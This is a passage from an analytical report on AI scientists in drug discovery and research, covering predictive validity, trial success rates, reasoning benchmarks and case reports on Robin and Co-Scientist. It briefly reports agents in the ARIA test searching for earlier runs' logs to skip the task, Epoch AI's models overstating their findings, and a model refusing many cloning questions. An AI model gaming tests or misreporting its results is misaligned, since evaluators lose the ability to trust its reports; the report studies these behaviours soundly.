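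The model applies to the early stages of drug discovery, where fewer than about one candidate in ten would succeed. It isn't a measurement, and predictive validity is very hard to measure because companies never give people the thousands of compounds that fail in the laboratory. Some history fits the model well. According to *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022), tests of a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 produced more antibacterial drugs than screens of some 10 million compounds against isolated bacterial targets around 2000. Supporters of the theory chose this example, but the difference in scale is too large to dismiss easily.

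Results in animals do not always predict results in humans. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents, found evidence that 20% of the studies had led to human trials. Of the 83 drug therapies whose later history it could trace, three were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury studied, and four more had qualified success.

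In *The predictive validity crisis*, Scannell and Singh (2025) apply the argument to AI. They say that some early AI-first drug companies chose test systems because the systems suited machine learning, even though they captured human disease badly. Running a poor test faster produces false positives faster, which then fail in expensive trials. By contrast, researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and watching what happened. As Scannell puts it, "people are a pretty good model of people", although this kind of testing was slow and ethical rules now prevent most of it.

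### Can reasoning improve a test?

If an AI scientist can raise predictive validity by thinking, reasoning could do more for drug discovery than a hundred times as many robots. But if higher validity needs new cell cultures, tissues or animals, somebody has to develop those in a wet lab first.

Cancer research shows what better reasoning could have done. From the 1940s to the 1990s, most work on cancer drugs aimed to kill dividing cells, and researchers tested the drugs on fast-growing cell lines. Some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Scannell and colleagues point out that researchers had known since the 1960s that growth rate predicted how well a cancer responded to these drugs. The tests found drugs that cured some rare, fast-growing cancers but did little for most patients with advanced disease. Researchers could have worked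 out from the existing literature, without a new experiment, that the tests would be misleading for slow-growing tumours. Rodriques hopes that a system that reads everything would make this sort of connection.

Scannell and colleagues recommend systematically checking how closely each laboratory model matches the human disease in features such as genetics, symptoms and response to known drugs. For Alzheimer's disease, they estimate that an expert would need several weeks to set up the criteria and another week or two to assess each rodent model. This work is mostly reading and judgement, so an AI scientist might do it for hundreds of models.

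Reasoning can also steer a project towards existing evidence from people. Scannell and colleagues report that drug projects supported by human genetic evidence are about twice as likely to succeed as those without it. The support is strongest when a mutation in a single gene causes a condition close to the one the drug is meant to treat. Drug Target Review cites Vertex and Regeneron as companies that have done well by choosing diseases with unusually strong genetic evidence. An AI scientist with access to genetic databases could look for more such diseases, though drug companies have been looking for years and some diseases have no such evidence.

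But researchers can know that a test is bad without having a better one. Developing drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly was impractical until researchers invented the replicon, a system in which the virus's genetic material copies itself in cultured cells. Most cancer models also lack the genetic variety that helps real tumours become resistant to treatment. In 2010, researchers engineered mice with more realistic variety and found that switching off the gene that drove the cancer lost most of its benefit. An AI might have suggested engineering those mice, but it could not have known the result without the experiment.

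Reasoning can also make matters worse. Scannell and Bosley show that a second test can lower the share of good candidates if its results agree closely with the first test but only weakly with what happens in patients. An AI that learned to rank drugs from the results of one mouse model might have this effect, because its rankings would match the mouse results and the match would look like confirmation.

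Laboratory automation could help improve the validity of experiments as well as their number. Scannell and Bosley propose standard collections of drugs with known effects in people. Laboratories could run these through each test to see whether it separates useful drugs from useless ones, and a liquid handler is well suited to such repetitive work. But telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes a sample of hundreds, and few diseases have that many drugs with known results. For new kinds of treatment, it can take decades to find out whether a test was any good, so an AI scientist would get very little feedback.

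### Fifteen candidates for one drug

A candidate drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety, phase II is the first substantial test of whether the drug works in patients, and phase III tests it on a larger scale. The median time from the first trial to approval was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug companies and sells data about them. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive for Applied Clinical Trials, gives 8.9 years for 2024, so development has recently slowed.

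Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, estimate that the whole process, including laboratory work, takes more than 13 years on average. Together the two figures suggest that a drug spends about three years in the laboratory before its first trial, and it must then get through phase I before it reaches phase II. The estimate is rough, because one figure is a median and the other is an average from older studies. If AI scientists and robots eliminated those three years, Amdahl's law implies that the whole process would shorten by less than a quarter.

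The failure rates leave more room for improvement. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023:

| Stage | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% |
| Phase II | 28% |
| Phase III | 55% |
| Regulatory approval | 92% |
| All stages | 6.7% |

At these rates, companies start trials of about 15 drugs for each one that reaches the market. Doubling the success rate in phase II alone would cut that to between seven and eight. A wrong idea about the disease usually shows up in phase II, so better choices would help most there.

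Filipova and colleagues collected failure rates from 25 publications and found that about 90% of drug candidates failed in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. On average, 77% of failures had biological causes, mainly that the drug was unsafe or didn't work, and the rest had commercial or strategic causes. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, and the studies they drew on overlap and use different methods. Norstella's similar figure comes from Biomedtracker, a commercial database that some of those studies also used, so it isn't an independent check.

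The first results for drugs developed with AI show a gain only in phase I. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed phase I over the latest three years, a much higher rate than for similar programmes without AI. In phase II, the two groups did about equally well. The AI-enabled group was small, and there were too few phase III results to analyse.

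The AI companies' gain in phase I looks real. A high pass rate can also mean that a company is letting weak drugs through, and Norstella attributes part of the industry's falling rate to companies that now stop such drugs earlier, which saves money. But if the AI companies were letting weak drugs through, their phase II results should have been worse than average, and Roland reports that they weren't. If the other rates in the table stayed the same, a rise in phase I success from 47% to 75% would lift the overall rate from 6.7% to nearly 11%.

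Most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew, and fewer used it to find the target. That would explain the pattern, since designing a better molecule can make a drug safer but doesn't make the theory of the disease more correct. This evidence suggests that AI has improved the design of drugs more than the choice of targets, but the programmes that used AI to find targets are too few and too recent to settle the question.

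### Waiting for patients and cells

Clinical trials must still recruit patients, however good the hypothesis or automated the laboratory. Median enrolment time was more than 16 months in 2025, up from about 15 the year before, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026). Cancer trials account for much of the increase because they recruit slowly and made up a larger share of the total, even though they recruited slightly faster than before. The gaps between successive trials also grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

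Some of this waiting is administrative, and the IQVIA executive thinks AI could reduce it by finding eligible patients and preparing the next trial before the current one ends. His company sells such services, but the suggestion is plausible. It calls for software that organises people rather than an AI scientist. Better science could help indirectly if it led companies to choose more effective drugs, which they could test in smaller trials that fill sooner. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many.

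Other waits are part of the biology, and faster machines can't shorten them. Some mouse models of disease give no useful result until the animals are old, and a trial that measures survival after two years has to follow its last patient for two years.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes earlier, such as a substance in the blood. Choosing that measure well takes reasoning, and a poor choice lowers predictive validity. Cancer researchers have often judged drugs by how much a tumour grows in about 35 days, which is quick but a poor guide to resistance that develops later. If the team in the illustration halved its two months of bench work this way, and its hit rate halved as a result, it would need 40 months to succeed instead of 30.

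## Tests of reading, hypothesis-making and reasoning without a laboratory

In the model of the research loop, better reasoning helps mostly by raising the hit rate, which can only be measured by running experiments. Tests without a laboratory can measure skills that should raise the hit rate, such as finding the right paper, spotting the flaw in a procedure or dropping an idea that the data contradict. These tests have an advantage over published discoveries because every system attempts the same tasks and failures are counted too.

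Other evidence comes from fields that don't need a wet lab, such as mathematics. AI scientists do extremely well in some of these fields and poorly in others, which suggests that reasoning is still a limit.

### Finding an answer in the literature

In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested PaperQA2, the second version of FutureHouse's literature agent, against people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science.

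PaperQA2 has four tools, and a language model decides which to use next. The search tool turns the question into keywords, collects candidate papers and splits their text into chunks. The evidence tool first uses a quick mathematical comparison to pick out the 30 chunks closest in meaning to the question. A language model then reads each one, summarises whatever bears on the question and scores its relevance. The citation tool finds more papers by following references to and from the useful ones. The answering tool writes a reply from the best summaries. If the evidence seems insufficient, the agent can search again with different words.

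Even looking up a fact takes some judgement about what is relevant. Accuracy fell when Skarlinski and colleagues removed the summaries and gave the answering tool the raw chunks, and it fell further when weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the summaries. A version that ran the same steps in a fixed order also did worse.

The test, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings that appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. White gives the example of asking roughly what percentage of fruit flies with a certain mutation finish developing. The human participants had about a week and could use any online tools and their institutions' journal subscriptions. They were paid $3 to $12 per question.

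PaperQA2 and the people answered about the same share of all the questions correctly, 66.0% and 67.7%. PaperQA2 had higher precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, at 85.2% against 73.8%. Out of every 100 questions, PaperQA2 got about 12 wrong and declined 22, while the people got about 24 wrong and declined 8. PaperQA2 was therefore better at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly, which is useful because a scientist loses more by planning an experiment around a wrong answer than by getting no answer.

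Skarlinski and colleagues also ran the agent on 93 biology papers to look for claims that other papers contradict. It flagged 2.3 per paper on average, and experts agreed with 70% of those they checked. This partly meets Rodriques's hope for a system that reads everything, although finding that two papers disagree doesn't show which is right.

### From questions to research tasks

LitQA2 was part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology tests, and newer models came close to full marks on some of them. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) replaced the set with more than 1,900 harder tasks. Most have no multiple-choice options, and the model often has to find the source itself. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new tests than on the old ones, depending on the model and the type of task.

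Some of the tasks are close to laboratory planning. In one group, an expert puts an error into a procedure, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and describes the bad result, and the model has to name the error. In another, the model designs a complete cloning procedure, which joins pieces of DNA into a new sequence, and software simulates the steps to check that they produce the right sequence. In a third, based on systematic reviews in medicine, the model has to work out why a panel of experts excluded a particular study.

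This table gives the best score by any model on a selection of tasks from the *LABBench2* leaderboard. Edison Scientific built the benchmark and publishes the scores. The leaderboard dates from March 2026, according to Edison Scientific's *Edison Advances*.

| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Read a table supplied as an image | 95% |
| Find a fact in a clinical trial record | 93% |
| Explain why experts excluded a study | 90% |
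| Find a fact in a research paper | 85% |
| Find the right paper, then read a table in it | 70% |
| Read a figure supplied as an image | 66% |
| Find the error in a laboratory procedure | 62% |
| Look up a record in a specialised database | 45% |
| Work with DNA and protein sequences | 44% |
| Find the right paper, then read a figure in it | 43% |
| Find a fact in a paper's supplementary files | 37% |
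| Design a cloning procedure | 36% |

Most of the low scores reflect trouble finding information and copying it accurately more than a lack of scientific insight. Models could read a table when given it but often failed to find it themselves, and they made mistakes when copying DNA sequences thousands of letters long. Laurent and colleagues conclude that better reasoning alone won't fix this and recommend better document search and dedicated sequence software. The cloning score also understates what models can do. In the UK AI Security Institute's *LABBench2*, a separate run of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of the 14 cloning questions on biosecurity grounds.

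Scores have since risen. The best average on the March leaderboard was 61%, for GPT-5.2. According to Zeeb (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, Google was reporting 86.2% for its Gemini 3.8 Flash and 84.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by September. The tools and the mix of tasks may have differed between the two sets of results. Developers can also train models on such tasks, and White's slides present LAB-Bench tasks as a training signal. Still, a rise of 25 points in about six months suggests that most of the weaknesses in the table were fixable.

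Drawing a conclusion from many papers seems to be harder than finding a fact in one. Princeton University's *SciConBench* tests agents that search the web and write conclusions, which are scored against those of experts. The best agent in the original preprint scored 0.337 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of its statements were correct with how many of the experts' points it covered. The benchmark now has more than 9,000 questions, and a live page tracks newer models.

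Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LABBench2 leaves out wet-lab work, vague goals and projects that run for weeks. A high score therefore shows that a model can do many of a research assistant's separate tasks when each has a known answer. The ability to propose something new is much harder to test because there is no known answer to check against.

### Many models, few hypotheses

Without laboratory experiments, nobody can say how many of an AI's new hypotheses are true, but researchers can measure how much the hypotheses differ from one another. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, using an experiment they call the hypothesis hivemind.

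The study used 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, along with 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to recover the hypothesis behind them, so the models should agree. In the other, a model read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond it, which left plenty of room to differ. Each model answered ten times per paper in each task, giving 24,480 hypotheses.

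Bisht and colleagues compared the hypotheses using a program that turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Two new hypotheses from the same model about the same materials science paper had an average similarity of 0.72. The average was only slightly lower, 0.64, when the two came from different companies' models. In biology, the averages were 0.76 and 0.69. Hypotheses about different papers averaged only 0.39 in materials science and 0.30 in biology, so the scores do separate ideas that differ.

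A second measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For ten hypotheses, it starts from the ten-by-ten table of their similarities, divided by ten. The eigenvalues of that table, written λ, add up to 1, and they are more even when the hypotheses have less in common:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Ten identical hypotheses score 1 for diversity, and ten with no similarity score 10. Ten hypotheses from one model about a materials paper scored 2.9 on average. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised the score only to 3.6. In biology, the same change raised the score from 2.6 to 3.1.

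This overlap makes laboratory capacity less useful. In the earlier illustration, testing ten independent hypotheses at once gave a 65% chance of at least one success. If ten overlapping hypotheses are equivalent to only 3.6 independent ones, the chance drops to about 32%. Treating the Vendi score as a number of independent hypotheses is crude, but robots that run ten tests at once are a poor investment if the tests mostly repeat one another. The overlap could also affect a whole field. Bisht and colleagues worry that laboratories looking for new battery electrolytes would get suggestions from the same few well-studied families of materials, whichever company's model they asked. Adding a critic agent to rank the suggestions wouldn't help much, because it can only choose among ideas the model has already produced.

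The prompt told each model to base its hypothesis on a gap or open question that the paper identifies. A paper may name only two or three, so human readers given the same instruction might also have converged, but the experiment had no human group for comparison. Hypotheses with similar wording can also make opposite claims. "Arginine protects yeast from caffeine" and "arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast" would probably be close neighbours, although an experiment could support only one of them.

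Bisht and colleagues put much of the blame on the last stage of training, when developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. Their result fits that explanation, but they didn't compare models from before and after that stage, so it fits equally well with all the models having been trained on much the same literature. They also argue that this literature leaves out practical know-how and failed experiments. Whatever the cause, asking models from several companies is a weak way to get variety. A laboratory that wants variety would do better to give each model different papers or a different approach, though the experiment didn't test that.

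### Noticing a problem and acting on it

An AI scientist also has to interpret results, and scores on this depend heavily on how much judgement the task needs. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes a test in which models investigate real biological datasets. On November 5, 2026, Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 in first place with 81%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was just behind at an average cost of 37 cents per problem. Models do much worse on the problems in the test that human experts found difficult. Zeeb reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 90.1% of the problems that people could solve and 49.4% of the difficult ones.

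Even so, most research is messier than a dataset with one answer hidden in it. *LifeSciBench* argues that benchmarks such as LABBench2 still don't test expert judgement thoroughly. OpenAI has tried to measure that judgement directly, which it calls "research taste". Its *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* uses the term more narrowly than White uses "taste", to mean the chain of decisions in an analysis about what the data can support, what an early warning sign should change and when to give up the original plan.

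*GeneBench-Pro* has 129 such problems, 82 of which outside experts reviewed. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro scored highest, at 31.5%, compared with 12.0% for GPT-5.5 and 16.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model from another company. Models often completed much of the analysis and even noticed what was wrong with the data, but then failed to act on it, like an analyst who notes that one batch of samples looks odd and then leaves it in. These scores may soon be out of date, because the models are older than the leaders on BioMysteryBench and scores rose quickly from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6.

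Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and others that found signs of the same weakness in more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief because it had been refuted in only 26% of cases. The underlying language model explained far more of the variation in success than the surrounding program did, so improving the program alone is unlikely to fix the weakness.

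In the earlier model, the hit rate does not rise over the course of a project if the agent fails to revise its ideas. The team in that illustration would have abandoned its central idea after ten failures in a row. An agent that registered the failures but carried on with the same idea would keep running experiments that cannot succeed.

### Hidden rules in invented worlds

None of these tests lets a system choose its own experiments and learn from them. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built one that does and describe it in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* They built it for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The test has five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so a model cannot just remember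 the answer. The agent investigates with three to six simulated instruments, which require no bench work.

The agent, Albert, uses a language model in several roles. An explorer takes the first measurements. A theorist then proposes competing hypotheses and an experiment for each. A director picks the most useful hypothesis to test, and a technician runs its experiment. A chronicler condenses the records when they grow too long for the model to take in. The cycle repeats until the director decides that the theory is complete or until 24 hours have passed.

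The best models found many of the rules. GPT-5.5 found all five in chemistry and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the causal world but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three areas (ecology, physics and genetics), so GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of some 25 rules overall. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

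This is the most direct evidence here on whether reasoning or laboratory work limits AI scientists, because the laboratory imposed almost no constraint. There were no cells to grow and no handling errors, and a model could run another experiment at any time. The models still failed to discover several rules. More robots wouldn't have helped, because the models either didn't run the right experiment or didn't interpret its result correctly.

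The scoring was also generous. Rowstron and Chadha counted each model's best of three runs in each world and didn't deduct points for false rules, so a model that found three rules and made up two more could score as well as one that found three and stopped. But relying on knowledge of nature, which is an asset in real research, hurts a model's performance in these worlds. The test may therefore overstate how careful models are and still understate how good they would be as working scientists.

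In a second ARIA test, the agent had to blend 40 ingredients into the best possible material using noisy measurements, and every experiment after the first 15 reduced its score. Some versions of the agent could write their own analysis code or keep notes on strategy from earlier runs. These additions brought surprisingly little automatic benefit, partly because models used them so differently. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, while GPT-5.4 ran about 35. If each experiment took a day in a real laboratory, Gemini 3.1 would need about five months and GPT-5.4 about five weeks. The choice of search strategy, which is cognitive work, would therefore largely determine how much laboratory time the project needed.

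Rowstron and Chadha also had to isolate the agents' working files, because some of the agents searched for the logs of earlier runs instead of rediscovering the rules. This would have ruined the test, although consulting earlier records is sensible in ordinary research.

### Mathematics and theoretical physics

A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Bisht and colleagues note that if a step fails, the program returns a detailed error within seconds. They therefore exclude mathematics from their case against autonomous AI scientists.

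In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, who writes on the forum LessWrong, ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI was therefore not mostly finding counterexamples, which a large enough search can turn up without much understanding. Language models can evidently reason well enough to make major discoveries, at least in a field where somebody has already stated the problem precisely and decided that it matters.

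Results in theoretical physics are similar, although the answers are harder to check. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations with well-defined answers. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

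Those errors show that even an expert's answer key can be unreliable when no program can verify it. They also suggest that, for this kind of work, checking may soon be harder than calculating. But the test covers only part of a physicist's job. Somebody else chose the calculations, and a correct calculation can still follow from a theory that doesn't describe nature.

### Machine learning research

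Machine learning research needs no wet lab either. Its experiments are programs, which an agent can write, run and measure by itself. The builders of these systems also know this field best, so it seems like a field where AI scientists should excel.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

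Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents worked on two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

These studies are small, covering one invention task and two research questions. Epoch AI's test also set a hard comparison, since the human method was presumably chosen as a target because it had worked when many other human attempts had not. The agents' failures are still informative, because the agents could run the experiments but lacked a good enough idea of what to try and an honest reading of what they had found.

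### Cheap checking

Removing the wet lab doesn't by itself make an AI scientist productive. Neither mathematics nor machine learning research needs one, yet AI scientists' results in the two fields differ greatly. A good part of the difference comes from how hard it is to find out that an idea is wrong, and how clear the answer is.

A failed proof is wrong at a particular line, and the agent can repair that line and try again thousands of times. A failed training method gives a disappointing number that might be due to the idea, the settings, a bug or bad luck, and telling these apart takes further runs that cost money. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one. Feedback is even slower and harder to interpret in materials science. According to Bisht and colleagues, a computer simulation of a material takes hours and only indirectly indicates whether the material is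 stable, while an attempt to make it can take months and produces a result that somebody still has to interpret.

Quick checks also serve as the verifiers that reinforcement learning needs. White's slides list the training tasks for a FutureHouse model that reasons about chemistry, which total about 578,000 examples. Tasks whose answers a program can verify, such as identifying the working parts of a molecule, often have tens of thousands of examples each. Tasks whose answers come from past measurements have far fewer, with 336 for acidity and 23 for one property of light-sensitive molecules. Producing more would require measuring more molecules. For one large group of tasks, which involve changing a molecule's solubility, part of the check is another AI model's prediction. This makes examples easy to produce, but the chemistry model can then learn the predictor's mistakes, which is the danger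 Rodriques saw in simulated wet labs.

Another possible explanation for the gap between fields is that the successes came on well-posed problems and the failures on open-ended ones. This is hard to separate from the explanation based on ease of checking, because a precisely stated problem is usually easier to check. The ARIA worlds help a little to separate the two. Experiments there required almost no resources, but no instrument could confirm that a theory was complete, so the director had to judge when to stop. Performance was middling, which suggests that experiments needing few resources are less useful than a conclusive check.

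So having an easy and decisive way to check ideas matters at least as much as not needing a laboratory. A system with such a check can get by with mediocre judgement, because the check rules out the bad ideas. Otherwise, somebody has to decide what to try and what to believe, and this remains a limit even when no physical work is left. Rodriques's guess that a model could generate 100,000 ideas and then find the right one looks plausible for mathematics but much less convincing for machine learning research.

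### What carries over to biology

This comparison is a poor guide to biology's future because the fields differ in more than how hard it is to check a result. AI companies have put great effort into famous mathematical problems. djbinder's count also includes only solved problems and omits failed attempts, so it doesn't provide a success rate that could be applied to biology.

A bigger difference is that mathematicians and theoretical physicists usually have everything they need before they start. The answer follows from axioms or an accepted theory, so they can reach it with enough thought. Whether a compound slows a disease depends on facts about cells that may not be in any paper or database, so a system could reason perfectly and still not know the answer. Success in mathematics therefore can't show that better reasoning would help biology as much, or how much biology would gain from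 much cheaper experiments.

The failures in machine learning research don't fully apply to biology either. A biologist often needs a sensible next experiment more than a new method, and models may be better at choosing experiments than at inventing methods. The closest evidence from biology is GeneBench-Pro, where the best model failed two-thirds of the problems even though the data were already on the computer. Judgement clearly limited those models, but the test involved no laboratory work, so it can't show whether judgement was a bigger limit than the laboratory.

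Biology has some quick checks, but they are limited. In LABBench2's cloning tasks, software can confirm within moments that a procedure should yield the right DNA sequence, but it can't determine whether living cells will then take up that DNA and make a working protein from it.

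## Case reports of AI hypotheses tested by people at the bench

Several teams have used an AI scientist for the reading and reasoning, then tested its proposals by hand. The best-known cases involve FutureHouse's Robin and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist. Nature published papers on both on May 19, 2026, according to Nature Asia. Edison Scientific's Kosmos works on existing data, so it enters the research loop later.

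### Robin and the ageing retina

FutureHouse used Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Robin*, a preprint from a year before the Nature paper. People gave Robin the name of the disease. Robin wrote general questions about it, and Crow, a literature agent built on PaperQA2, answered them. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, with a test in cultured cells for each.

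A second language model then judged the ten proposals in pairs, and the winning proposal was about the retinal pigment epithelium. This layer of cells behind the retina swallows and digests the worn-out tips of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make the cells swallow more of these tips. It reviewed about 400 more papers, named 30 existing drugs, and had another agent, Falcon, write a long report on each drug.

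The drugs went through a tournament too. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, so Robin had the judge compare 300 pairs picked at random. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry–Luce turned the results into a ranking by giving each drug a strength s, such that:

P(drug i beats drug j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The program finds the strengths that best fit the recorded wins and losses, so beating a strong drug counts for more than beating a weak one.

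FutureHouse based the judge's instructions on comparisons that experts had made. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge repeated its choice 88% of the time, and the experts 61%. The judge therefore imitates experts consistently, but these results don't show that the drugs it picks work. FutureHouse's attempt to teach taste from people's preferences is a reason to be cautious about assuming they do.

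The researchers tested the top five candidates on ARPE-19 cells, a standard line of human retinal cells. They grew them until the cells covered the bottom of each well, then let them mature for another seven days. They added a drug, waited an hour, and added beads that glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. Three hours later they ran the cells through a flow cytometer, which measures the light from each cell. Finch, Robin's data analysis agent, found that Y-27632, a compound that blocks the enzyme Rho kinase (ROCK), had increased phagocytosis.

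Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells. The researchers did, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", which somewhat overstates Robin's role. Robin proposed having the cells swallow fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because they had them available. They also took the drug doses from the literature and told Finch what kind of analysis to run. Robin produced outlines of experiments, which somebody had to turn into protocols. These were ordinary decisions,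 but the experiment couldn't have happened without them.

### How large the effect was

Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analysed the data calculated a 1.75-fold increase. Ripasudil still counts as a hit because both analyses showed an effect, but the figures differ by a factor of more than four.

The human analyst took one extra step, subtracting the background glow of cells that had no beads. That background was minimal, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. A more likely cause is gating, in which the analyst draws boundaries on a plot to separate healthy single cells from debris, clumps and dead cells. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that scientists gate differently and that this can change the conclusion. Finch's results also vary from run to run. Robin can launch ten analyses of the same data and combine them, which helps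 with random variation but not with a mistake that most of the runs share.

Another reason to doubt ripasudil's lead over Y-27632 is that Ghareeb and colleagues tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at only 20, because they used the highest dose they found in the literature for each drug. They say that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

### How new the idea was

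Ghareeb and colleagues looked for the source of Robin's idea to use Y-27632 and found a single paper in its literature search that described the compound improving phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, a form of the disease in which abnormal blood vessels grow. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020) had also already screened human retinal cells for compounds that increase phagocytosis, in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*.

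Critics on Twitter called the discovery obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, White said this was great because it meant people believed the result. The FutureHouse team said that, as far as they knew, nobody had previously proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form. They also conceded that the discovery was not a "move-37" moment, referring to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo.

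The critics are right that the inference was short, but researchers often miss short inferences. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that also protects hearing. This protection follows directly from an action that researchers had characterised by 2010, but nobody found it until a large screen ten years later. Robin's result is decent evidence that an AI scientist can make the kind of connection Rodriques hopes for.

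The 2026 update to FutureHouse's post describes a bolder proposal, the experimental compound KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody had proposed it for macular degeneration, and no human has taken it. Ripasudil is a less original proposal but much closer to use in patients, since doctors already know a good deal about its safety in the eye.

### Whether it would help a patient

Robin's search assumed that poor phagocytosis contributes to the disease. Some of the evidence came from *RPE phagocytic function declines in age-related macular degeneration* (Inana, Murat and colleagues, 2018), which found that retinal cells from four donors with the disease swallowed much less than cells from three donors without it. The sample was small, and the comparison doesn't show whether weak phagocytosis is a cause of the disease or a consequence, a question that *Proteins Associated with Phagocytosis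 Alteration in Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cells* (2022) also raised.

If the cells swallow less as a consequence of the disease rather than a cause of it, a drug could make them swallow more without improving anyone's sight. The 2026 work adds tests in primary human retinal cells, taken directly from donors. This reduces the worry about relying on one cell line, but it doesn't settle whether reduced swallowing causes the disease. In terms of the earlier model, Robin's result is a success in a laboratory test of unknown predictive validity.

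### Five drugs for scarred livers

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Co-Scientist uses many agents that repeatedly generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower task than Robin's. People asked the system which epigenetic changes (those that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence) might be worth targeting. Experts selected three of its top-ranked hypotheses, and Co-Scientist identified drugs for them.

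In *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025) tested the drugs on organoids, tiny clumps of human liver tissue containing several types of cell. They imaged the organoids repeatedly to track scarring and toxicity. Two of the three drugs reduced scarring without harming the cells, and according to Google DeepMind they also promoted regeneration. One of the two was vorinostat, which US regulators had already approved for a cancer. Peltz had picked two other drugs from his own reading and decades of experience, and neither helped.

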